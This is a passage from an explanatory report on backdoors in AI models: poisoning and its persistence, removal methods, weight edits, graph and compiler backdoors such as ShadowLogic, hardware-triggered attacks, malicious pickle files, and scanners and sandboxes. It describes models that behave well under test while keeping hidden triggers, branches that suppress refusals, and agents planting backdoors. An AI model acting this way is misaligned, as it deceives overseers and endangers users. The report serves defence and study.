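Most models go through further training before anyone uses them, and a backdoor can survive this in a weaker form. In 2017, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network recognised 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than one without the backdoor, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker.

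The best-known study of hidden behaviour in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which penalises bad answers that testers provoke). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. The researchers built these models deliberately, so the study does not show how common such models are.

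The two-part loss helps to explain why safety training can fail. A developer who fine-tunes on clean data reduces only the first sum, and nothing in that data penalises the model for what it does after the trigger. The backdoor may still fade as a side effect of changes to the weights.

Newer measurements vary widely, as one would expect of a side effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write and run code, with a backdoor that made them issue a command that would leak credentials. The backdoor worked every time at first. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8 per cent of cases for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20 per cent for the one with 7 billion and 7 per cent for the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8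 per cent. Each figure is based on 100 test cases, so the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful.

In other experiments, further training weakened backdoors less. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, fine-tuned two backdoored models with 4 billion parameters on clean instructions, and the attacks still succeeded in 69 and 65 per cent of cases on average. Some backdoors were nearly gone and others almost untouched. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that training a poisoned reasoning model on 10,000 preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems lowered the attack's success but left it above 50 per cent. The training also made the model worse at its normal work.

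At the other extreme, Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with about 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. But those examples countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that behaviour cannot write them.

Targeted removal works much better when the defender knows something about the backdoor. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has already found the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger and finds the direction b, a list of numbers, that best separates the two. The simplest edit replaces a weight matrix W with W − b(bᵀW), so that part of the model can no longer produce anything along b. This also weakens refusals, because b overlaps with the directions that a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, harmful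 answers rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE holds four refusal directions nearly fixed during the edit, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. Across six attacks, it cut the attacks' average success rate from about 99 per cent to 1.7 per cent on one model and 5 per cent on the other, with less than 1 per cent loss of capability.

Iwahana and colleagues' method can weaken a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger, but the defender must know the attacker's aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with the same aim and a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same aim change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the dummy also weakens the original. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the original backdoors' success rates fell from 55–93 per cent to 0–7 per cent. Removal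 became unreliable when the dummy had a different aim from the original. The researchers did not test the method against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, similarly found that removing one backdoor can suppress some others with different aims. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. For example, training a model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French. A control run of the same length on clean text left the backdoors in place. The effect was weakest for backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, a simple example of a forced output.

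### Are laboratory backdoors too artificial?

These results may not apply outside the laboratory. Many of the triggers are strings that no normal user would type, so an attacker would have to find a way to get them into the model's input. Behaviours such as printing gibberish or switching to German are easy to learn and do little harm. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behaviours might need more data.

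Hu, Hu and colleagues answered much of the objection in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's server. One trigger was an artificial string. The other was ordinary text that could occur in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after training.

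The ordinary text was the more effective trigger. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. By this measure, the largest model's backdoor succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5 per cent with the artificial one. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and their scores on standard benchmarks matched those of clean models.

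The study also shows why the figure of 250 documents should not be assumed to apply to every behaviour. The 0.1 per cent share amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with the artificial trigger and 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Planting a behaviour that survives three stages of clean training seems to take far more poisoned documents than planting gibberish that researchers measure straight after pretraining.

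The effect of model size is less clear. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor survived better in larger models, with the ordinary trigger's success rate rising from 13.1 per cent in the smallest to 92.7 per cent in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of poisoning, which used public web discussions to make models favour one entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15 per cent. One possible reason is that this bias had no special trigger and affected ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the question remains open.

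The command in Hu and colleagues' study was always the same string. They did not test whether poisoned pretraining could plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a coding agent edits. That part of the objection remains unanswered, but it is less reassuring for a model that recommends pump speeds, where an attacker might need only one wrong number at the right moment.

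## How can a finished model be altered without retraining it?

An attacker who can write to a finished model's files can tamper with it directly, without waiting for someone else's training run to turn poisoned data into a backdoor. In the formula y = f(x; w), this attacker can edit the weights w or add operations to the computational graph f. An attacker can also alter the compiler, which translates f and w into instructions for a particular processor. An insider can also leave the model unchanged and alter the scoring code, the ordinary program that feeds inputs to the model and handles its answers.

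| Change | Access the attacker needs | After fine-tuning | After conversion | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | Write access to the weights | May fade quickly | Usually remains | Comparing the weights with a trusted copy |
| Branch added to the graph | Write access to the model's definition or graph file | Usually remains | Usually remains | Comparing the whole graph with a trusted copy |
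| Altered compiler | Control of the compiler or part of it | Returns when someone compiles the model again | Enters at this step | Auditing the compiler's source code |
| Altered scoring code | Write access to production code | Remains | Remains | Code review and version history |

### Editing the weights

Researchers developed weight editing partly to correct a model's mistakes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing, which changes a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. The method replaces one weight matrix W with

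W′ = W + u vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. If h is the internal signal that reaches this matrix, the matrix's output changes from Wh to Wh + u(vᵀh). The number vᵀh is large when the text concerns the chosen landmark and close to zero for most other text, so most answers stay the same. A benchmark with thousands of questions on other subjects is unlikely to reveal the edit.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used this method in a demonstration called PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J, an open language model, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded the copy to Hugging Face from an account with almost the same name as the real developer's. Mithril edited its own copy and published the result as a warning, so the case is not evidence that criminals have done the same, although AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites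 it as something that has happened "in the wild". A hash would have protected only users who got the reference value from the real developer, because an impostor can publish a correct hash of the altered file.

A finished model can be altered by editing its weights directly, which used to require a specialist. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, describes a November 2026 paper in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open models that process images and text. The agents did this without retraining the models, at a cost of under 30 dollars per backdoor. The smallest edits changed 0.0003 per cent of the weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. The best success rate was 100 per cent. Microsoft researchers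 planted a backdoor in a language model by changing a handful of dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. These edits change the stored model, unlike attacks that flip individual bits in a running computer's memory.

Later training can overwrite edits to a model's weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) planted different backdoors in networks that recognised German traffic signs, then fine-tuned the networks on Belgian signs. A backdoor made by editing weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the new data, one made by poisoning faded slowly, and one built into the network's structure did not fade. The experiment used small image networks, so it does not show how long a rank-one edit would last in a large language model.

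### A second path through the graph

A grid operator might use a model to forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. With an added branch, the model's graph would look like this:

- Normal path: weather, calendar and recent demand → learned layers → ordinary forecast
- Added path: the same inputs → test for a rare condition → fixed forecast
- Selector: outputs the fixed forecast if the condition holds, and otherwise the ordinary one

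Let n(x; w) be the ordinary forecast and a the fixed one. If d(x) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, the output is

y = (1 − d(x)) × n(x; w) + d(x) × a

Whenever d(x) = 0, the second term vanishes and the altered model gives exactly the same forecast as the original. Its measured accuracy can change only if the condition occurs in the test data. Suppose the operator tests on a year of 8,760 hourly records, and the original model's average error is 2 per cent. If the condition held for one hour and the fixed forecast was wrong by 30 per cent, the average error would rise to 2.003 per cent.

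Further training does not remove the branch, because neither d(x) nor a has weights to adjust. On ordinary data, training changes the normal path just as it would without the branch.

The first published design, by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, was cruder than this. It added operations that sent large numbers into the network's later layers when an image contained a small mark. On a standard test with ten kinds of object, the altered network classified 80.2 per cent of unmarked images correctly, against 81.4 per cent for a normal network. With the mark, its accuracy fell to 10.0 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers then discarded the weights and trained the same structure from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The new network identified every marked face as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that answer in advance, because it depended on the new training.

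*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes most of these limits and lets an attacker choose both the condition and the output. The researchers built 12 types of backdoor, which differ in how they detect the condition, how they carry the signal through the network, and whether they force a particular answer or any wrong one. In tests on a small image classifier, all 12 types worked every time and none reduced accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers trained the altered and normal networks from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical bit for bit.

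The same study showed that an attacker can add such a branch after training. In a finished classifier with 92.96 per cent accuracy, an exact detector caused no loss of accuracy, while imprecise ones lowered it by up to 2.2 percentage points. The branches increased running time by a median of 5.4 per cent, although one type made the network more than 100 times slower. An operator with reliable timings for the original model might notice even the median delay.

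Reading the model's code is an unreliable check. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 students, about half of them doctoral candidates in fields related to machine learning, and told them that the code might contain backdoors. Given two minutes per model, the students found the backdoor in 37 per cent of the altered models they examined. They also suspected harmless parts in 63 per cent of these models. The researchers describe the results as anecdotal because the group was small, and a professional audit would take longer than two minutes.

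The researchers recommend inspecting the graph after the compiler has optimised it, when a separate path is easier to see. This can produce false alarms, because the graph of a clean YOLOv5 object detector also contains a part that looks like a backdoor. Another defence puts small trainable layers before and after the model, which can distort the trigger before the backdoor detects it. In the researchers' tests, this disrupted the backdoors and preserved accuracy. Inspection may become harder as more developers use automated tools to design networks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, warns that such tools can hide malicious logic in complicated structures.

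### ShadowLogic and deployed models

In October 2024, HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic, a method for adding a branch to a trained model's computational graph. The branch consists of ordinary model operations, so a scanner that looks only for executable code won't detect it. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* describes an example in which an object detector ignored people whenever a certain everyday object was in view.

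*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) applied the method to two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The added branch suppressed the models' refusals when a trigger phrase appeared. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to 62 per cent for Phi-3 and 70 per cent for Llama. Responses took 1.2 per cent longer, or about 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

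The attacker needs write access to the exported model file. ONNX, the widely used file format in these tests, has no built-in check that the graph is unchanged. A defender who compares only the learned weights with the original's would miss the branch. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the whole graph and comparing it with the approved version each time a company deploys the model.

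The evidence that ShadowLogic backdoors survive fine-tuning is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. HiddenLayer said in its announcement that they do, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this on their two language models. They rely on Ring and Divyanshu's *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), which used an image network that identifies people. The results of Langford and colleagues make persistence plausible, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and does not delete its operations. HiddenLayer also says that the backdoor survives conversion to other formats, but a developer who copies only the weights into a clean definition of the model would not copy the backdoor's branch.

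Changes to a model's computation graph can also mix the data of users whose requests share a batch, as *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows.

### An insider's rule in the scoring code

An insider may be able to get the same result with a few lines of ordinary code. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes an employee or contractor who adds a rule to the program that runs a model in production. The rule recognises an unrealistic combination of customer details and returns a favourable decision. In the load forecaster, a similar rule could replace the forecast after the model calculates it. Retraining the model would not remove the rule, and the hash of the model file would still match.

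The main defence is to treat scoring code like any other critical software, with version control and a record of who changed what. This works only if nobody can bypass the process, as someone reportedly did when changing Grok's instructions in May 2025. O'Reilly also suggests rejecting impossible combinations of inputs and comparing each answer with that of a simpler, trusted model. For example, a grid operator could have staff review any forecast that differed greatly from one based on the same day last week. The article reports no tests of these proposals. The comparison would also miss a forced forecast that differed from the simpler one by no more than usual.

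### Changing the compiler

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that a malicious compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the same kind of attack on machine learning models. They modified TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it added a trigger detector and a forced output to the models it compiled. The attack succeeded every time on images and text, and did not change the output on any clean input.

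The attacker must control the compiler, or at least the part that handles one kind of processor. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to reach a victim: distributing a compiled model, distributing an infected compiler, or contributing malicious code to a compiler that others maintain. In the last two cases, a company could retrain its model on clean data and still get the backdoor again the next time it compiled the model.

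Checks on the training data, the weights or the original graph cannot find this backdoor, because it does not exist until the model is compiled. Comparing the original and compiled models' answers would help only if the test included the trigger. The image trigger was one of 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to search. The text trigger was one of about 4 million, and it did not occur in Wikipedia.

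After translating the machine code of one infected language model back into readable form, the researchers counted about 600 lines that the compiler had added to a 12,000-line function. Someone who knew exactly what to look for could find the added lines, but Clifford and colleagues consider detection impractical in general. A digital signature would not help if the keyholder had unknowingly used the infected compiler.

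One possible defence is to run each input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise would destroy this trigger, so a large difference between the two answers would be suspicious. Clifford and colleagues warn that this doubles the computation and that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. The extra computation would matter little for a load forecaster that runs once an hour. For safety-critical uses, they advise against precompiled models and proprietary compilers that customers cannot verify.

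Even an untampered conversion can activate a backdoor already in the weights. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack that stays inactive at full precision and activates when an engineer rounds the weights to save memory. It succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases on average. An operator therefore needs to repeat its tests on the converted model, even if it trusts the conversion software.

### The same file on different hardware

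Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which a processor adds them can affect the last digits of the result. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum that should equal 1, for which an Nvidia A100 processor returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905.

Such a small difference can change a classifier's answer only if the two highest-scoring answers are almost tied. The researchers altered image classifiers to create a near-tie for one chosen picture, which then got different labels on different processors. They tested three networks on five Nvidia set-ups. The attack succeeded over 94 per cent of the time for every combination except one, where two set-ups produced identical numbers. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance.

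The attack became ineffective with five chosen pictures instead of one. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data left at most 6 per cent of the backdoors working, so a customer who adapts a downloaded classifier might remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a more serious example, in which the hardware determined whether a language model took an action. The researchers sent the same greeting to two copies of an altered Qwen model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The copy on an A100 server replied politely, but the one on an Apple Mac made Codex open the Calculator program. The weight files had identical hashes, and the model's code did not check which device it was running on.

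The Mac and the A100 handle extremely small numbers differently. In a test of 4,096 multiplications, the Mac returned zero every time, while the A100 returned the correct non-zero results. CertiK had tampered with the model before either machine loaded the file, by training it so that this difference affected its behaviour. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

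A grid operator might test a forecaster on a rented cloud server and then install it on a smaller machine in its control room. A matching hash would prove that both computers had the same file, but not that they would produce the same forecasts. CertiK advises testing a model on the hardware where it will run. That should expose a backdoor like the one in *FloatDoor* (Loose, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which the platform activates on any input. If a backdoor requires both particular hardware and a rare input, even a test on the right machine could miss it.

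## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

An edited weight or an added branch changes a model's answers. An attacker can also use a model file to run code on the computer that opens it, before the model has answered anything.

The weakness is in serialisation, which writes a model to a file so that another program can later rebuild the model's objects. These include large tables of weights, and often the layers, settings and training records. Some formats store only data in a fixed layout, while others store instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loading program carries out in order.

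Pickle, the serialisation tool built into the Python programming language, stores data as a sequence of commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small virtual machine reads these commands and keeps the intermediate results on a stack. Some commands create simple objects such as true-or-false values. Others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. In a harmless file, the function might read weights from disk and arrange them in a table. But pickle does not limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands with the permissions of the person or service that opened the file. Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011, and Hawkins's team at IBM used it to take control of machines in authorised tests.

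### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face released SafeTensors, a format that stores weight values and no instructions, in September 2022. Independent security audits support its reputation for safety. Other formats pose an intermediate risk. According to the software security company JFrog (2025), TensorFlow and Keras models can run code when a program loads them or when they make a prediction, depending on their structure. JFrog says that models in GGUF, a format popular for language models, can also run code when they make a prediction, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in the format.

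Safer formats have not replaced pickle. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that, in March 2025, 44.9 per cent contained a pickle file and 21 per cent offered only pickle. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and SafeTensors files had 1.7 billion downloads, but that figure does not show which file users opened. Someone who fine-tunes a language model published in SafeTensors may also reintroduce pickle by adding a pickle file with the training settings.

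SafeTensors removes the instructions from the weights file, but using the weights still requires code that defines the layers. Widely used libraries contain this code for standard designs, but the publisher of a new design often supplies it alongside the weights. Running the publisher's code requires as much trust in them as opening a pickle file from them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about custom layers, the code that prepares inputs, and any other libraries the model needs.

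The library that loads a model can also have flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed one in Keras that let a model file run code even when the file used the newer format, which users considered safe, and the library's safe mode was on. Weeks later, some of the scanners on Hugging Face still did not flag files that exploited it.

### Malicious files on public hubs

In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, most of them in the pickle-based PyTorch format. JFrog said most of the supposedly malicious code on the site came from researchers and bug hunters showing that an attack was possible, for instance by opening the calculator. One model, however, opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to an outside server through which someone can send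 commands. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the server used by such a model, but no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later.

A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs (2025), announced that it had found two more models with reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. These models also looked more like a test of a method than an attack on particular victims.

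Later counts are higher. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports JFrog's finding that malicious models on Hugging Face increased 6.5-fold during 2024. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 495 malicious models, whose code opened reverse shells, collected passwords or ran system commands. But the hub has also grown quickly, with 1.4 million new models in 2025, and more companies now search it for malicious models.

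The newest large study, Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), examined 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face and none among 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle. It describes two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was a reverse shell that users downloaded 108 times in three days, and the other collected information about the victim's computer and sent it out. By 19 August, the study had found another 105 malicious models among a further 224,164 on Hugging Face, including two that were real-world malware.

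Digregorio and colleagues found 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. All three scans found similar rates, between three and five malicious files per 10,000. These are minimum rates, since each scan may have missed some malicious files. An operator who downloads a few well-known models is unlikely to get a malicious file by chance, but the rates are of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker who prepares a file for a particular company.

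### Why scanners raise so many false alarms

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on each model's page. Most of its scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it and look for functions listed as suspicious. The same function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code contained within model weights "is not always malicious".

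JFrog reviewed all the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and judged more than 96 per cent of the warnings to be false. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Ali and Case got a similar result when they ran four static scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, but a manual check found that only eight were malicious, so 98.6 per cent of the flagged models were false alarms. Malicious files are so rare that even a scanner that wrongly flags only a few per cent of harmless models will produce mostly false alarms.

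Static scanners also miss some malicious files, because nobody can list every function that an attacker might misuse. In March 2025, JFrog reported 25 malicious models on Hugging Face that no other scanner had identified. Of the 41 that Ali and Case found, the four static scanners each caught between 29 and 93 per cent. That comparison favours Ali and Case's own system, ModelShield, because it selected those 41. In the fairer 10,000-model check, ModelShield found five of the eight.

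Even a correct warning helps only if people act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models in use, in more than 5,000 code repositories as well as over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads. The researchers also identified recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models. None included a check of the model's origin, such as verifying a digital signature, and developers often switched off the loading library's protections.

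Many of these flags may be false alarms, and a file that could run harmful code may not contain any. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers treat warnings than of how many projects run malware. Companies describe their own habits more favourably, with 97 per cent claiming in JFrog's 2026 survey to have certified governance of the models they use.

### Allow-lists of permitted operations

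An allow-list permits only the functions a model needs to load, so the defender does not have to foresee the attack. PyTorch's built-in version, the weights-only mode, permits a small fixed set of functions and has been on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4 per cent contained a model that would not load in this mode. Some library maintainers turn the mode off to keep such models working, so their users depend on scanners again.

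PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate allow-list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which kinds of object a model contains and which functions are needed to restore them. This takes a median of 14 seconds and only has to be repeated when the library changes. PickleBall then replaces the ordinary pickle loader and allows only the functions on the list. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when its file contains a harmless leftover from training.

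The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It blocked all 84 malicious files and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for PyTorch's weights-only mode. Loading took a median of 1.75 per cent and an average of 2.62 per cent longer.

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 44 were YOLO object detectors, mostly because their files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. A utility that uses YOLO to inspect photographs of pipes would often run into this problem. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

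### Isolated loading without a network

Operators should also plan for a malicious file that gets past every check. They can open new models in a sandbox, such as a separate virtual machine that holds no passwords, access keys or customer data. Ali and Case did their analysis in isolated virtual machines of this kind and limited the processor time, memory, open files and additional processes each model could use.

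Blocking outgoing connections is especially useful because reverse shells and data theft both depend on them. Loading a model from a local file normally doesn't require contacting another computer, so a blocked attempt is also a good warning sign. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows why the machine should hold no credentials.

The restrictions have to stay in place after loading, because 19 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's study did their harm only when someone ran the model. The other 22 did it on loading. A sandbox can have flaws that let code escape, and one of the 41 models tried to gain higher privileges on the machine. Operators therefore need to keep the sandbox software up to date and separate from important systems.

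### Monitoring of system calls

A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program. These requests are called system calls, and a monitor can record them whatever the model's file format.

Digregorio and colleagues based their monitor, RE-MOAT, on the observation that harmless models make much the same requests. Loading a PyTorch model, for example, involves reading the model file and certain library files, but not starting a new program. The researchers recorded the requests made by 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then wrote an allow-list of between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of library and stage. RE-MOAT treats any action not on the relevant list as suspicious.

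RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in one test, including four based on a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers had finalised the allow-lists beforehand, so the test simulates a defender's first encounter with each attack. In the scan of 77,974 files, all 23 that RE-MOAT flagged were malicious, so there were no false alarms. The researchers checked only the flagged files by hand, so the number of malicious files RE-MOAT missed is unknown. They had also excluded 10,815 files that needed additional software.

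ModelShield takes the opposite approach and looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. It loads each model, runs it on an artificial input and links each system call to the operation that caused it. This separates the model's behaviour from the normal activity of the surrounding software.

Both monitors were also tested on PickleBall's collection of files, with small differences in which files the researchers included:

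| System | Malicious files caught | Harmless files refused or flagged | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Median 1.75 per cent of loading time |
| RE-MOAT, original labels | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 | Average of 0.1–2.3 seconds for set-up and up to 3.2 seconds for tracing |
| RE-MOAT, revised labels | 59 of 59 | 0 of 275 | The same |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Median 12.3 seconds per model |

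The monitors' lower detection rates partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 files as harmless, 18 of which did little more than print a message. ModelShield missed 37 files, and 23 of these ran without doing anything harmful. An operator might still want to reject a file that prints an unexpected message, because its author could have put a damaging command in the same place. PickleBall would block such a file because it restricts what a file may do, whether or not the action is harmful.

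Nine of ModelShield's other misses are more worrying because the files needed Windows or software missing from the test machine, so their code could not work there but might have worked on a victim's computer. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five of the nine. A utility should therefore test a model with the same operating system and libraries that it uses in the control room. Even then, a monitor records only what happens during the test, and Ali and Case acknowledge that code may stay inactive until a particular input or time.

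The best choice also depends on how many models someone has to check. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, excluding download time, which is more than the 3,800 that Hugging Face gained on an average day in 2025. A hub of that size could not review thousands of wrongly refused models by hand. A utility that installs three models a year can tolerate PickleBall's false refusals, and can often avoid pickle by choosing a SafeTensors version that runs on a standard library.

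### What a sandbox cannot stop

All these defences protect the computer, not the model's answers. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoors in the weights from PickleBall's threat model, and Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions. One reason, which Digregorio and colleagues note, is that the matrix calculations inside a model make no system calls, so a monitor that records only system calls cannot detect a change in the numbers being multiplied.

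A grid operator might run its demand forecaster in a sandbox that only lets it read weather and consumption data and write one forecast an hour. A copy with a backdoor in its weights would read the same data, perform the same number of multiplications and write one forecast an hour. If the backdoor's trigger made the forecast 30 per cent too low, the model would still have broken none of the sandbox's rules. The sandbox has to let the forecast through because the control room needs it.

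## Can a model be changed while it is running?

A model can still change after an operator has verified its file, loaded it in a sandbox and tested its answers. To run the model, the server copies its weights from disk into working memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the calculations. The model's answers then depend on this copy, so someone who changes it can change the answers without altering the file on disk or its hash.

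A server may run for weeks without loading the file again. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not normally cover that period.

### The demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on its work with NVIDIA. The report describes an "integrity gap" between the file the operator loaded and the runtime state that produces the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, 2026). The gap affects weights, system prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task).

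In one example, the researchers altered a model's weights. Lyngaas reported for CNN that chatbots on compromised hardware can give faulty and dangerous answers. The report also says that a small change could subtly bias a coding model towards unsafe libraries or weaker security checks (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). This describes only a possibility, so it is not evidence that the researchers produced those effects.

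The attacker must already control what the report calls a "sufficiently privileged component", such as the firmware (the software built into a device), a memory controller or a management processor. Geller names the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker with that much control could also read users' data or replace the model's answers before they reach users. Changing the runtime state is attractive because the change can stay "outside the visibility of traditional security controls" (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

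Eclypsium sells a platform that checks the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, so it benefits if customers worry about this layer. NVIDIA's participation is some reassurance that the technical basis is sound. But the demonstration shows only what an attacker can do after gaining privileged access, not how often attackers gain it.

### How reading memory can change it

Flaws in memory chips can let an attacker without special privileges change a running model. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Reading one row of cells slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, but the next refresh normally repairs the loss. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row thousands of times between refreshes, which can drain a nearby cell enough to flip its bit. The program never writes to the other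 row, so the rules against writing to other users' memory do not stop it.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, which companies use in workstations and rent out in the cloud. Flipping a bit required activating a memory row at least 12,300 times within a refresh period of about 23 milliseconds.

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign S, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction M:

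value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

For 0.5, S is 0, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and M is 0. Changing the first binary digit of E gives 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit of 0.5 that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
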